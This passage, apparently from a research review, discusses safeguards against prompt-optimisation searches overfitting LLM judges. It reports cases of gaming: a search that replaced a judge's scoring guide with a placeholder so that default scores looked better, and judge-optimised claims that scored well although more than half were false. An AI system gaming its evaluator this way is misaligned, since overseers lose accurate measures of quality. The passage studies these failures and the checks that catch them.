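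Measuring a bias doesn't remove it from the search. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for replacing the current best instructions, including one that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions. Over complete runs, these rules did no better than keeping the highest-scoring instructions. Larger test sets improved the final instructions on a question-classification task but not on maths problems.

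New questions don't correct a biased judge either, so that problem needs a different kind of check.

### Other judges and human checks

A judge from another model family detected only part of the failure in Yang and Shi's experiment. GPT-6 Astra rated the judge-optimised claims higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six comparisons. The total score it gave them rose by 0 to 0.33 points, so the total alone gave no grounds for rejecting the harness. Separate ratings would have shown the drop in quality, but not that more than half of the claims were false.

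Changing the judge's input may be easier than changing the model. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, hiding the earlier drafts was enough to bring GPT-3.5's scores close to the human ones. It's unclear whether this still works after a long search has optimised against the judge. The checklist of requirements in Zhao and colleagues' MADE is meant to make the judge more consistent, but a consistent judge can still have a weakness that the search finds.

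Human spot checks are good at finding gross failures. In one of Wahi's early searches, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's output, so it silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The search promoted the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it.

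People are less reliable at making fine distinctions. When 16 researchers and engineers rated the quality of prompts for Singhal and colleagues, their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few spot checks are therefore unlikely to show which of two decent prompts is better.

### Early stopping

Early stopping has the weakest evidence of these safeguards. Yang and colleagues suggest that fewer steps might reduce overfitting, but they didn't test this. Pan and colleagues' results with GPT-3.5 offer some support, because human scores fell in the last round. But the judge's scores didn't show this decline, so choosing when to stop would have required human ratings.

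Stopping a search early may still be too late to prevent inflated scores, and it can cut off real progress. In Hu and Tang's searches, most of the inflation appeared in the first few rounds. In Chen and colleagues' searches, the audit results kept improving as the benchmark scores rose, so an early stop would have lost useful improvements. Periodic checks against held-out data or human ratings can distinguish these cases, but a fixed limit on rounds can't.
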